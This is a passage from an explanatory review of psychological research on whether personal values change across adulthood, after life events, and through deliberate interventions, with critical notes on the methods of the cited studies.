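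The general-population panel also suggests that people's values become more stable with age. Across the four value groups, scores correlated at .45 on average between the ages of 21 and 23, and at .64 between 42 and 46, even though the second interval was twice as long. The activists showed no such increase. In a smaller study, *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues (2016) followed 270 people who were between 20 and 28 at the start. They found high stability even at these ages, with average correlations of .69 over the first four years and .77 over the next four. Both are well above the Dutch average for adults of all ages. This suggests that questionnaires and samples affect the correlations at least as much as age does, so it is safer to compare ages within one study than across several.

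The young adults in Vecchione and Schwartz's study came to care more about conservation and self-transcendence and less about achievement, much as the Germans did. But they also came to care more about power, which became less important to young people in the Netherlands. The high-school students came to value power over other people more and benevolence less, so people do not move steadily towards concern for others as they grow up. Together, the panels support only the conclusions that values change faster in early adulthood than later, and that between their twenties and forties people on average move towards security and concern for others and away from excitement and success.

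Researchers can study much larger samples when they compare people of different ages instead of following the same people over time. *Human Values Across the Lifespan* (Gvirtz, Montecchi and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 80,814 people aged 18 to 75 who had completed a survey on *Time* magazine's website. Most were young, and many were American. *How your personal values change as you age* (Setionago, 2026) reports that people's scores on the four value groups explained about 4% of the variation in their ages, while their answers to the 20 separate questions explained about 12%. Older people put more weight than younger people on respect but less on behaving properly, and the broad groups hid these opposite differences because both count as conformity. This is good evidence that the value groups are too coarse to capture how generations or age groups differ. It does not establish that a person's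 values change with age, as Setionago's headline suggests, because nobody in the study answered at two ages.

### Similar numbers, opposite headlines

Milfont, Milojev and Sibley (2016), in *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood*, followed 3,962 New Zealanders aged 25 to 75 for three years. They concluded that value priorities were "highly stable", except for conservation among women, which was most stable at around 50 and less stable afterwards. Smallenbroek and Stanciu describe the same results as "moderate stability". In the German study, Smallenbroek and colleagues describe people's relative positions as highly stable but conclude that adults' values are not stable.

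| Study | People | Span | Correlation between waves | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milfont and colleagues | 3,962 New Zealanders | 3 years | (not compared here) | Highly stable, with one exception |
| Leijen and colleagues | 1,599 Dutch people | 12 years | .44 to .60 | Quite stable, with change mainly in the young |
| Smallenbroek and colleagues | 242 German activists | 18 years | .48 to .69 | Not stable |
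| Smallenbroek and colleagues | 7,833 Germans | 26 years | .32 to .72 | Not stable |

The German activists' correlations are mostly higher than the Dutch ones, yet the German study concluded that values are not stable, so the correlations can't explain why the conclusions differ. They differ partly because the teams set out to test different claims. Smallenbroek and colleagues were arguing against the theory that values form in youth and then stay fixed for life, and any reliable trend after the age of 30 counts against that theory. Someone who wants to know whether last year's answers are a fair guide to this year's could reasonably call the same trend small.

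Short studies can miss gradual changes in values too. In the larger Dutch analysis, universalism rose by 0.021 standard deviations a year, faster than any other value. That comes to about 0.06 over three years, which is easy to dismiss, and 0.2 over ten. Over a period as short as three years, changes in how people use the rating scale can also obscure changes in their values. Smallenbroek and Stanciu note that in New Zealand the average ratings of all four value groups fell. Centred scores can't all fall together, so people may have been giving lower ratings in general by the end.

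The least convincing argument that values change relies on variation in each person's answers over time. Smallenbroek and colleagues divided the variance in scores into differences between people and differences between one person's answers at different dates. Differences within one person's answers made up about 45% of the variance among the activists and about half in the general population, and the researchers attribute them to change within persons. But these differences also reflect passing moods and careless answers. Steady individual trends explained only about 5% of the total variance in most cases, 10% for conservation in the general population, and 1% to 2% in the larger Dutch analysis. These figures probably underestimate lasting change, because a steady trend doesn't capture some of it, such as a sudden shift after a divorce. Even so, the 45% is mostly evidence that people's answers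 fluctuate. Average scores moved over ten or twenty years, which is stronger evidence that adults' values change, but the movement was modest.

### More important values are more stable

An average correlation also doesn't show how stability differs between the values a person cares about most and the rest. Lake and colleagues compared the answers of 2,875 Australians in 2017 and 2019. Across 20 narrow values, the correlations averaged .55, close to the Dutch figure. They then used quantile correlation, which estimates how closely the two sets of scores go together around a chosen level of importance. For wealth, the correlation was .25 around the 20th percentile of importance and .92 around the 80th. At the 80th percentile, the average for all 20 values was .77, about the same as for personality traits. The stability of traits depended much less on their strength.

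Lake and colleagues suggest that people act more often on the values they rank highly, and that acting on a value strengthens it. Circumstances would then change less important values more easily. The main exceptions were benevolence and security. For benevolence, or caring about the people close to oneself, the correlation was .50 at both the 20th and the 80th percentile. The researchers attribute these exceptions to the social pressure nearly everyone feels to act on these values, however much they personally care about them.

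The scoring may exaggerate the pattern. Scores ran from 0.25 to 4, and a value scored 1 if someone picked it as most important as often as they picked it as least important, so the scale spread out the important values and squeezed the unimportant ones together. The scoring is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because Lake and colleagues found a similar one in a related test that used ordinary ratings. If the finding holds up, an assistant's record of what a user ranks highest should stay accurate longer than the rest. The woman with the job offer might be a partial exception, since her concern for her partner falls under benevolence.

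### Whether people foresee their own change

Users may be poor at predicting how their priorities will change, which would limit what an assistant could learn by asking them. In *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) recruited 2,717 adults aged 18 to 68 through the website of a television show and had them rate ten of Schwartz's values. They then randomly assigned people to answer again either as they would have ten years earlier or as they expected to ten years later. To cover the same decade of life, they compared the changes that 18-year-olds predicted with the changes that 28-year-olds remembered, and so on up the age range. People consistently remembered more change than those ten years younger predicted. The gap was smaller at older ages but still present after 50.

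The values study did not measure how much anyone had actually changed, so people might have predicted their future change correctly and exaggerated their past change, as Jarrett (2013) objected in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*. Quoidbach and colleagues had tried to rule this out, but only for personality. In a separate panel of 3,808 Americans, personality scores taken about ten years apart correlated at .52, using a type of correlation that also counts changes in level. In Quoidbach and colleagues' own sample, remembered and present personality correlated at .51, and predicted and present personality at .65. They inferred that people remembered past change about accurately but predicted too little future change.

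That comparison leaves out measurement error. The panel members answered on two occasions years apart, so random error lowered the agreement between their answers. People who predict their future answers do so minutes after giving their present ones, so the same mood and reading of the questions probably affect both. If the panel's questionnaire had a reliability of .8, the corrected figure for actual stability would be .52 / .8 = .65, which is what people predicted. On that assumption, the predictions were accurate, and people remembered more change than had occurred.

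The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg raised a different problem, which *Reflecting on the end of history illusion illusion* (2013) explains with an example about extraversion. The same problem applies to values. Suppose a man rates security at 4 and thinks that in ten years he is equally likely to rate it 3 or 5. His best single guess is 4, so the researchers would record that he predicts no change, even though he is certain his rating will change by a point. According to the same post, readers of Ellenberg's blog reanalysed the data sets that allowed it and found that the effect largely disappeared.

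Quoidbach and colleagues did have evidence that avoids the problem of direction. They asked 1,163 people how much they had changed "as a person" in the last ten years and how much they would change in the next ten, and the gap between reported and predicted change remained. But the answers about the past again relied on memory, and the question wasn't about values. In another study, with 7,130 people, they asked about facts that are easier to remember, such as whether someone had the same best friend ten years ago. A version of Ellenberg's objection applies to this study. Someone who thinks there is a 40% chance they will have a different best friend in ten years should answer "the same", and if everyone reasons this way, nobody predicts a change that 40% of them will experience.

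The best test is to record people's predictions and measure the same people later. Researchers have done this for life satisfaction, and they disagree about the result. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020), in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, found that Americans in a long-running panel underestimated how much their satisfaction would change in either direction. Busseri and Harris (2020), in *Life satisfaction and the 'end of history illusion'*, found the same on average among 2,390 people, who predicted a change of 0.82 points on an eleven-point scale and experienced a change of 0.97. But only 36% expected too little change, while 38% were accurate and 26% expected too much. Random error also inflates the 0.97, for the same reason as in the personality comparison.

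None of these studies compared people's predictions about their values with their values ten years later, so it is still unclear whether people underestimate how much their values will change. The panels give some reason to think that a 21-year-old who expects to have the same priorities at 33 is more likely to be wrong than a 54-year-old who expects the same at 66.

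## How life events and education change values

Values may change fastest in early adulthood because many people leave home, study, start work, move to another city and have children within the same fifteen years. In *The Structure of Intra-Individual Value Change*, Bardi, Lee and colleagues followed 135 Australian adults for two years and found that recent life events predicted how much people's values changed somewhat better than age did. But the events may not have caused the changes, because people choose many of these events partly based on what they already value. Someone who cares about helping others is more likely to study psychology, and someone who prizes security is less likely to emigrate.

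### Selection can look like socialisation

Suppose a survey finds that final-year psychology students rate benevolence at 5.0 on average, while final-year business students rate it at 4.2. This gap could have arisen in at least three ways.

| What happened | Psychology, before entry | Psychology, final year | Business, before entry | Business, final year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection only | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
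| Socialisation only | 4.6 | 5.0 | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| Some of each | 4.8 | 5.0 | 4.4 | 4.2 |

In the first row, the students already differed when they arrived and their courses didn't change their values, while in the second they started out alike and diverged because of their courses. The gap can also widen when students leave. If the business students who care most about helping others switch to another degree, the average concern for others among business students falls even though no student's values have changed.

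Researchers can tell these histories apart by measuring values before people enter a setting. They also need a comparison group, because people grow older while they are at university. If students and non-students both come to value security more between 18 and 21, the degree isn't the reason. Researchers subtract the comparison group's change, as they would in an experiment. But because nobody assigned the groups at random, they have to assume that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the event.

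Another approach, the fixed-effects model, compares each person only with themselves at other times. This removes every difference between people that stays constant, such as their upbringing, but not differences in how their values were already changing. If a 17-year-old who is becoming more liberal goes to university and continues to change in the same way, the university may appear to be the cause. In an article for Wonkhe, a British higher-education site, Simon describes comparing siblings to check whether a degree makes people more liberal or whether liberal people are more likely to get one. Siblings share parents and much of their childhood, but the one who went to university may always have been more liberal.

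### Adding up the studies

*Do Values Change After Major Life Events?* (Pop and David, 2026) combined 35 studies of value change. Most measured people before and after an event, but some simply measured them at two dates or compared two cohorts. The table gives the paper's estimates as Hedges' g and leaves out deliberate attempts to change values. A dash means the paper reported no significant estimate based on more than one sample.

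| Event | Self-transcendence | Conservation | Self-enhancement | Openness to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage of time | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| Education | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| Emigration | – | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Economic change in the region | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| War or terrorism | – | 0.94 | – | – |

Self-enhancement changed as much with the passage of time as with education, and the other three groups of values changed more with time. These estimates therefore give no reason to think that education changes values beyond what growing older does, and Pop and David accept that time could also explain part of every other effect. The estimates for time are hard to reconcile with the long-running panel studies. Universalism changed fastest in the larger Dutch analysis, and even at that pace a change of 0.37 would take nearly 18 years.

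Every number in the table is positive, which is odd because conservation and openness to change are opposites in Schwartz's theory, and centred scores can't all rise together. Pop and David say they expected an effect but no particular direction, so they may have pooled the size of each change and ignored whether it was a rise or a fall. One of their sources supports this reading. The largest sample in the review has 54,931 people, the same number as in *Changes in Young Europeans' Values During the Global Financial Crisis* (Sortheix, Parker and colleagues, 2019), which found that openness values fell after the crisis. Yet the review's pooled effect of economic change on openness is +0.23.

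If the estimates give the size of each change but not its direction, part of each estimate is probably noise, because random rises and falls no longer cancel out. In the smallest study in the review, which had 36 people, chance alone would move the group's mean score up or down by about 0.12 standard deviations on average, if scores at the two dates correlate at .6.

The two largest effects, both for economic change, also rest on only two samples each. Sortheix and colleagues found that conservation values rose by less than 0.1 standard deviations. If theirs is one of the two samples and both count equally, the other would need a change of about 1.5 to bring the average to 0.79, a difference that missing signs can't explain.

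The estimate for war and terrorism comes from three samples, and its printed standard error is 5.847, the same as its Z score. Pop and David attribute the large standard error to small samples and mixed ages, but it is almost certainly a copying mistake. A standard error of 5.847 would give a confidence interval from about −10.5 to 12.4, while the interval they print, 0.62 to 1.25, implies a standard error of about 0.16. The review is useful as a list of which events researchers have studied, but the individual studies are better evidence for the size and direction of an effect.

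### Crises and attacks

Hardly anyone chooses to live through a recession, so selection is less of a problem, but it is hard to find people who escaped it to serve as a comparison. Sortheix and colleagues used the European Social Survey to compare the values of people aged 16 to 35 in 16 countries before and after the 2008 financial crisis. The survey samples different people each time, so the results show how young people as a group differed after the crisis, not how individuals changed.

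| Value | Change after the crisis, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Benevolence | +0.25 |
| Tradition | +0.08 |
| Security | +0.06 |
| Stimulation | −0.06 |
| Hedonism | −0.08 |
| Self-direction | −0.10 |

The pattern makes sense if hard times make people cautious and draw them closer to family and friends. But the sizes of the changes are less certain than their directions. All 16 countries count as "after the crisis" from 2010 onwards, so the variable that marks the crisis is the sum of the variables for the later survey years. The main model, as the paper describes it, includes that variable and a separate one for every survey year after 2002, so it can't distinguish the effect of the crisis from the effects of those years. The software has to drop one of the years, and the estimated effect of the crisis depends on which one it drops. A second model, which treats the survey years differently,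 gives the same direction for all six changes. Anything else that changed in young Europeans' lives around 2010 could still have contributed.

If insecurity was the cause, generous welfare states should have softened the effect. They seem to have done so for self-direction, which fell by 0.14 standard deviations where social spending was low and by 0.03 where it was high. But tradition rose more in the generous countries, which Sortheix and colleagues had not expected.

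Some of these changes faded. In countries with low social spending, the importance of power, achievement and conformity rose sharply just after the crisis and then fell back, while the rise in security and benevolence seemed to last until the study ended in 2014. An earlier study of young Finns found a quicker reversal. According to Bardi, Lee and colleagues, security became more important to the Finns after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and later returned to its previous level.

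### Transitions that people choose

In *Value Stability and Change during Self-Chosen Life Transitions*, Bardi, Buchanan and colleagues looked for selection and socialisation in police recruits, university students and migrants. They found clear signs of selection in all three groups, but much less evidence of socialisation.

The recruits filled in their first questionnaire in their second week, before they had worked alongside serving officers. They already valued conformity and power more, and self-direction less, than British people of similar ages. Nine months later, after prison placements and in some cases arrests, their values had not moved further in that direction. But only 39 recruits answered both times, enough to detect a medium-sized change but not one much smaller.

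The student study has the best check for selection. At the start of their degrees, psychology students put more weight on benevolence and universalism than business students did, and less on power. To see whether the first weeks of teaching had caused this, the researchers also questioned 107 applicants 8 to 11 months before their courses began. The same gaps were already there, at about 1 standard deviation for power, 0.7 for universalism and 0.5 for benevolence (converted from the paper's test statistics). Over the next two years, neither the 131 psychology students nor the 65 business students changed reliably on any of these three values. Their results are close to the selection-only row of the invented table.

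Within each course, though, some changes in values were correlated with students' career plans. Compared with their classmates, psychology students who were considering a management career by their final year had come to value power more since their first year, and those considering a high-paying career had come to value benevolence less. Business students who were more confident about a high-paying career came to value power more between their second and final years. The students may have been adapting to the career they had in mind, or may have picked it because their values had already changed.

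The third study followed 151 Poles who had moved to Britain. They first answered within three months of arriving and last answered 18 months later. The table compares their centred scores with those of people aged 20 to 40 in both countries.

| Value | People in Poland | Migrants on arrival | Migrants 18 months later | People in Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.48 |
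| Power | −0.67 | −1.39 | −1.08 | −0.93 |

On arrival, the migrants already valued self-direction more, and power less, than people in Poland. Selection probably explains much of this difference, although nobody measured their values before they left. Both values then rose by about 0.3 standard deviations. The migrants' profile across all ten values also moved closer to the British one, and the measured gap fell from .31 to .16.

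Bardi, Buchanan and colleagues interpret this as socialisation, but the two values that changed reliably are weak evidence for it. Self-direction started close to the British average and moved past it. Power was expected to fall, because British people value it less than Poles do, but it rose, bringing the migrants closer to both the British and Polish averages. Power would also have risen if the migrants' priorities were unusual in the first weeks after the move and then settled down. A comparison group in Poland, questioned on the same dates, would have helped to decide between these explanations.

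Other migrants have changed differently. Lönnqvist and colleagues followed Ingrian Finns, people of Finnish descent who moved from Russia to Finland, and found that security became more important to them. Bardi, Buchanan and colleagues attribute this to the insecurity of being a migrant, since security isn't an especially prominent value in Finland. Migration can therefore make people more independent-minded or more cautious, depending on the conditions they meet.

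To explain why only the migrants seemed to adapt, the researchers suggest that values change when many parts of life change at once. A police recruit who loves independence can still enjoy it at weekends, whereas a migrant gets a new job, home, language and circle of friends together. The idea is reasonable, but three studies can't establish it, because the three groups also differed in size and in how long the researchers followed them. If it is right, the woman with the job offer would be more like a new student than a migrant. Moving to another city would change her work and social life but not her country or language, and on this evidence her broad values would probably survive the move.

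### What a degree changes

Researchers often study economics and business students because people suspect that their courses make them more selfish. The evidence is mixed. In Israel, economics students valued self-enhancement more than other students did, but those finishing their degrees valued it no more than those starting, which suggests that the difference comes from who chooses economics rather than from the courses. In India, a study that followed business students found that they came to value self-enhancement more and benevolence less.

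The Indian result may not be specific to business education, because other young people changed in the same way. Bardi, Lee and colleagues followed 129 first-year students at a British university for a year and found that they came to value power more and benevolence less, by roughly 0.2 standard deviations each.* The same happened over nine months to 811 schoolchildren with an average age of 15, most of them in Germany. None of these studies had a comparison group outside education, so the students may have been changing as many people their age do.

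*These are standard deviations of the change scores, calculated from the published t statistics.

The evidence that university changes political views is better. *Achieving a university degree reduces authoritarianism and racial prejudice* (Scott, 2022) estimates how individuals changed when they graduated, using the 1970 British Cohort Study, which has followed people born in that year. Getting a degree made them less authoritarian and less racially prejudiced, but also more right-wing on economics. Scott concludes on the LSE's politics blog that selection and the degree itself both contribute to the gap between graduates and other people. Because the method compares each person with their earlier self, a liberal upbringing can't explain the result, though a drift in views that began before university still could.

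These outcomes are narrower than Schwartz's values. Someone can become less prejudiced by meeting people from other backgrounds without caring more about equality. So Scott's findings are compatible with those on the psychology and business students, whose broad priorities hardly changed.

### Parenthood, work and divorce

Sociotype's *How Your Values Change Over a Lifetime* describes a study in which Lönnqvist and colleagues (2018) followed Finnish couples from pregnancy until three months after the birth. The mothers came to put less priority on openness to change and more on conservation, especially those who had previously valued self-direction and stimulation highly.

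Measuring values during pregnancy is better than comparing mothers with childless women, but by then the couple have usually decided to have a child, and their values may have influenced that decision. Lindström, Guetto and Vignoli (2026), in *Value Change and the New Wave of Fertility Postponement in Western Europe*, investigate whether changing values help explain why women are having children later. Random error could also explain why the change was concentrated among mothers who began with high scores, because people with unusually high scores tend to score closer to the average the next time. And three months after a birth is too early to distinguish a lasting change in values from the effects of a demanding phase of life.

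Keskintürk's *Life-Course Transitions and Political Orientations* (2024) covered more events and followed people for longer, but it measured political attitudes rather than values. Keskintürk used four panels from Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom to estimate how marriage, a first child, the end of a marriage, a first job, unemployment and retirement affected 40 attitudes. For each event, Keskintürk compared people who went through it with similar people who hadn't, or hadn't yet. The median effect was 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

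Of the 240 effects, 43 were statistically significant, compared with about 12 expected by chance. Some of the 43 are therefore probably real, but most were small. The main exceptions came after a first job, when people trusted others less and became more conservative about immigration, by 0.08 to 0.10 on some questions.

### Change without a common direction

An average effect near zero can hide changes in opposite directions, for instance if divorce makes some people more conservative and others more liberal. In Keskintürk's data, people's answers did shift over the years, by a median of 0.14, although some of that is fluctuation.

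Bardi, Lee and colleagues looked for change of this kind in their Australian sample. They gave each person a score for the events of the past two years, with 100 points for the death of a spouse and 20 for a change of school. They also added up how far each person's values had moved, ignoring direction. The two totals correlated at .25, so events accounted for about 6% of the differences in how much people changed. Tradition was the only individual value that moved reliably more in people with eventful lives, and it didn't consistently rise or fall. The researchers suggest that after a severe shock some people turn to religion while others lose their faith.

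The police recruits' security scores may be another example. Their average barely changed, but the correlation between the first and second measurements was only .12. Police work protects other people's safety while risking one's own, so it could have made some recruits value security more and others less. With 39 recruits, though, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −.2 to .4.

The Australian result may have arisen because people who have just lost a job or a partner answer questionnaires less consistently, which would look like a larger change in values. Two measurements can't rule this out. *Continuity and Change in Values in Midlife* (Stockard, Carpenter and Kahle, 2014) found no relation between the events people reported and changes in their values. So far there is only weak evidence that ordinary life events change people's broad values, and even weaker evidence that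 a given event changes most people's values in the same direction.

### Values that rise and fall together

When a person's values change, conflicting values tend to move in opposite directions and compatible values tend to move together. Bardi, Lee and colleagues explain why with the example of an employee whose boss asks for something objectionable, so that obeying serves conformity but refusing serves self-direction. An employee who had come to care more about both values would feel torn every time this happened and would struggle to judge colleagues who obeyed. To escape the repeated conflict, the employee would eventually come to care less about one of the two values. Values that favour the same choice, such as conformity and security, could rise together without this conflict.

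To test this, the researchers subtracted each person's earlier score on every value from the later one and mapped which changes went together. The map resembled Schwartz's circle for the German-speaking schoolchildren, the Australian adults and both groups of British students, with one or two values out of place in each. People who came to care more about one value tended to care slightly more about its neighbours and less about its opposites. The fit was poorest over the shortest period, three months, when stimulation ended up near tradition and conformity.

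Centring the scores could produce some of this pattern automatically. If ten changes must add up to zero and all vary equally, the average correlation between any two of them has to be −1/9, or about −.11. But this constraint applies equally to every pair, so it can't explain why power and achievement rise together while power and universalism move in opposite directions. That difference must come from how people answer.

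It is harder to tell whether the pattern reflects lasting change. Bardi, Lee and colleagues measured each group only twice, and they acknowledge that they may have recorded fluctuations. A person in an adventurous mood, for example, may rate stimulation and hedonism higher and security lower, then return to their earlier ratings a week later. Such temporary changes would also follow the circle.

The pattern is also loose, since the two broad conflicts in Schwartz's theory accounted for only about a third of the variation in how people's values changed. If a user's choices suggest that she now cares more about her career, an assistant has some reason to suspect that she gives concern for others a lower priority than before. But that guess would often be wrong, so asking her would be safer than inferring the rest of her values from Schwartz's circle.

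## How far deliberate interventions change values

Experiments avoid the main difficulty with studying life events, because participants don't choose which group they are in. But if an exercise about helping others leads students to rate benevolence higher, their values may not have changed. They may give higher ratings only because they just spent half an hour thinking about benevolence, or because they can tell what the researchers hope to find.

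### Automatic and effortful change

In *The Dual Route to Value Change*, Bardi and Goodwin describe two ways a value can become more important to someone. On the automatic route, something in the surroundings brings the value to mind, and the person interprets the situation in its light without noticing. The language a person is using can bring a value to mind in this way. Among Chinese people fluent in English, those who answered a values questionnaire in English gave more weight to individualistic values than those who answered in Chinese. On the effortful route, something makes people think about how much a value matters to them, and they may revise their view.

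| Technique | What participants do | Main route |
|---|---|---|
| Priming | Read words or see pictures associated with a value | Automatic |
| Self-confrontation | Learn that their ranking of values conflicts with how they see themselves | Effortful |
| Giving reasons | List reasons why a value is or isn't important to them | Effortful |
| Self-persuasion | Write an argument for a value | Effortful |

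Bardi and Goodwin expect the effects of a single prompt to fade on either route. People remember events that fit their existing values and tend to forget or reinterpret the rest, so their old priorities soon return. A lasting change would normally need the same prompt many times, as when a migrant hears a new language every day. Occasionally one challenge might be enough, if it made someone think hard about what the value means for many parts of their life. People on the effortful route can also notice that someone is trying to change their values and resist, so Bardi and Goodwin doubt that direct persuasion causes much value change. Their account fits the panel evidence that much of the change in people's answers is temporary, but they don't specify how much repetition is needed.

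### Confronting people with their own ranking

The psychologist Milton Rokeach developed a method called self-confrontation in the 1960s and described the experiments in *The Nature of Human Values* (1973). Students ranked 18 values and then saw the average ranking of earlier students, which put freedom first and equality eleventh. They read that this meant the earlier students cared about their own freedom but not about other people's, and that opponents of civil rights had the widest gap between the two values. A student who had ranked the values similarly but believed in fairness would be dissatisfied with that ranking, and could resolve the conflict by moving equality up. A control group ranked the values without seeing any of this.

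Rokeach reported that the treated students still ranked equality higher more than a year later. They were also more likely to reply to a letter from the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, inviting them to join. The replies are the more convincing result, because the letter came months after the experiment and had no obvious connection to it.

The content of the argument seems to have mattered. When researchers replaced civil rights with labour unions and freedom with happiness, participants changed no more than the control group. When they replaced only freedom with happiness, participants ranked equality higher, but their support for civil rights did not increase over the next six weeks. So people can rank a value higher without changing their attitude to the cause most closely associated with it.

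Rokeach also found that participants changed about as much whether or not they accepted the interpretation of their own values, according to Bardi and Goodwin, who suggest that automatic processes contributed alongside deliberate thought. But the same result could arise if some students moved equality up only because the text had made a low ranking look bad.

*The great American values test*, by Ball-Rokeach, Rokeach and Grube, tried the technique on the public. In 1979 television stations in the Tri-Cities area of Washington State broadcast a half-hour programme made for the research, which viewers in nearby Yakima couldn't see. It encouraged people to reconsider how they ranked freedom, equality and "a world of beauty". Over the following months, organisations working for related causes wrote to residents asking for money. People who had watched the whole programme came to rank the target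 values higher, and they gave more. As with Rokeach's letter, people probably didn't donate to please the researchers. But viewers chose whether to watch to the end, and those who did may already have been more sympathetic to these causes. Comparing the two areas avoids that problem, but with only one area of each kind, any other difference between them could look like an effect of the programme.

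A later laboratory experiment tested whether changing some values also changes others. Maio, Pakizeh and colleagues, in *Changing, Priming, and Acting on Values*, had 175 students at Cardiff University rank 16 values. Students in four experimental conditions then saw an invented average ranking by fellow students, which put a different value group at the top in each condition. They compared it with their own ranking, read a flattering description of people with such priorities, and explained in writing why students might hold them. A control group did a memory task. Everyone then ranked 16 other values, so nobody could copy the list they had seen. The table gives the average change in rank, where a positive number means the value group became more important.

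| Values at the top of the invented ranking | Self-transcendence | Self-enhancement | Openness to change | Conservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | +2.34 | −2.60 | −0.13 | +0.38 |
| Self-enhancement | −2.49 | +2.33 | +0.12 | −0.31 |
| Openness to change | −0.30 | −0.49 | +2.40 | −1.76 |
| Conservation | +0.21 | −0.59 | −2.17 | +2.74 |
| None (memory task) | −0.06 | −0.25 | +0.18 | +0.05 |

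Part of this pattern is automatic, because ranks, like centred scores, can't all rise together. When self-transcendence rose by 2.34 places, the other three groups of values had to fall by about that much in total, or 0.78 each if they shared the loss equally. Instead, self-enhancement fell by 2.60 and the other two barely moved. In all four experimental groups, most of the loss was on the opposite side of Schwartz's circle, from about 70% in the openness group to 95% in the self-transcendence group, which is good evidence that people see these values as conflicting.

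The experiment is weaker evidence that anyone's values changed, because the students gave their second ranking in the same session, just after learning what their peers supposedly cared about. A student who had read that others were concerned for "the welfare of all human beings" could easily see that "social justice" and "forgiving" belonged to the same outlook. Maio and colleagues excluded the only nine students who voiced suspicion in interviews afterwards, but people can go along with what seems normal or admirable without suspecting anything.

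### Reasons, primes and essays

Values might be easy to change in a laboratory because people rarely have to defend them. Maio and Olson (1998), in *Values as truisms*, proposed that values are beliefs nearly everyone shares and hardly anyone questions, so people have few arguments ready for them. They asked students to analyse their reasons for holding particular values, and this alone changed how the students rated those values. The ratings did not change when the researchers had supplied supporting arguments.

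Maio and Olson also tested how well the new ratings predicted related attitudes. Among people who tend to adjust their behaviour to suit the company they are in, the new ratings were worse predictors than the old ones. After listing their reasons, these participants may have given answers that sounded right. Among other people, the new ratings predicted attitudes about as well as the old ones.

Arguments for a value can also make it harder to change. In Bernard, Maio and Olson's *The vulnerability of values to attack* (2003), people who first worked out arguments for equality were less persuaded by a message attacking it than people who had prepared no defence. An assistant that asks a user to explain why something matters to them could therefore change the user's answer at first and later make it harder for other people to change.

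Priming is meant to bring a value to mind without arguing for it. In one experiment by Maio and colleagues, participants unscrambled sentences that contained words such as "daring" and "humble", or the names of furniture. In another, people primed with achievement solved more of a puzzle and helped the experimenter less, while people primed with benevolence did the reverse. The researchers claimed only to have brought some values to mind, not to have changed them. Even that conclusion needs some caution, because psychologists dispute whether the effects of priming on behaviour can be reproduced. *Understanding Prime-to-Behavior Effects* (Wheeler, DeMarree and Petty, 2014) discusses this debate.

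In *Convincing Yourself to Care About Others*, Arieli, Grant and Sagiv (2014) used a 30-minute exercise to try to strengthen benevolence. Students read scientific evidence about the benefits of helping others and ticked off helpful things they had done. They then described one of these acts and wrote an essay to persuade a panel of reviewers that benevolence matters. The essay relies on self-persuasion, since people who argue for a position often come to believe it. The control group did similar tasks about how flexible personality is. This is a much better comparison than a memory task because both groups read, remembered and argued.

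The exercise made benevolence more important to participants in the United States, and a second experiment repeated the result in Israel, where students also became more willing to volunteer. In a third experiment, the effect lasted at least four weeks. Arieli and colleagues conclude that value change doesn't require invented feedback or information about social norms. They are right about invented feedback, but the reading material also gave the share of people who help others and suggested that most people are kinder than they are given credit for, which comes close to describing a norm.

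### A value, its salience or the expected answer

In *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks*, Russo, Danioni and colleagues (2022) reviewed 25 experiments based on Schwartz's theory, including those by Maio and Arieli. Nearly all reported a significant change, and the effects were mostly small to medium. Pop and David's pooled estimates for interventions are similar, at about 0.5 for both self-transcendence and self-enhancement, but they may have the same problem of missing signs as the rest of their review.

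Value ratings rose after students thought about their own death, remembered a parent comforting them, or read that a value is part of human nature rather than a product of society. It is hard to believe that such different exercises each reorganised people's long-term priorities within minutes. A simpler explanation is that ratings depend partly on whatever is on a person's mind at the time, which psychologists call salience.

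Participants may also give the answer they think the researchers want, known as a demand effect. This is more likely because 14 of the 25 experiments tried to change only self-transcendence values, nearly always to raise them, and most people like to be seen to hold these values. A student who has just written an essay praising kindness, for example, knows that rating kindness highly looks good. The three explanations can fit the same ratings at the end of a session, but they predict different results elsewhere.

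| What the intervention changed | Ratings weeks later | Choices in a seemingly unrelated setting weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| The value | Still different | Different |
| Its salience | Back to normal | Back to normal |
| Only the answer people give | Different if they remember what the researchers wanted | Unchanged |

A delayed questionnaire can therefore rule out momentary salience but not a demand effect. Measuring behaviour immediately doesn't rule out salience, because a briefly salient value can also affect behaviour. The best test is a choice people make weeks later with no reason to connect it to the study, such as whether to respond to the NAACP letters in Rokeach's research.

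Very few of the experiments came near this standard. Russo and colleagues found only two with a delayed follow-up, one after four weeks and one after three months. The four-week follow-up was in Arieli and colleagues' third experiment, which had 29 students in each group. It found an effect of 0.43, which would put the average treated student above about two thirds of the control group. But if students' ratings four weeks apart correlate at about .75, as they did over six weeks in earlier studies, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. Arieli and colleagues measured willingness to volunteer in a different experiment, so their results don't show whether the students whose ratings stayed higher also became more helpful.

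In the three-month study, Hirose asked 70 Japanese women at university to imagine how they would feel if they achieved each value on a list. A control group of 70 instead rated how much inequality women face in achieving those values. Many values became more important immediately afterwards, but three months later only protecting the environment, social justice and social order were still higher. If Hirose's list was about as long as the standard survey of 56 values, one or two such rises could be expected by chance.

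The largest effects in the review come from an experiment in which four people lived in a sealed space simulator for 180 days. Russo and colleagues take this to suggest that adapting to new surroundings changes values more than anything else does. That may be true, and it would fit Bardi and Goodwin's emphasis on repetition, but an experiment with four people and no control group can't establish it.

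Interventions don't always change the value they target. During the COVID-19 pandemic, 84 people completed four tasks meant to strengthen self-transcendence, or concern for others, through priming, self-persuasion and similar methods. Compared with a control group of 56, their conservation values rose, but their self-transcendence values did not. The researchers suggested that people at the time showed concern for others mainly by following rules and keeping their distance. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result.

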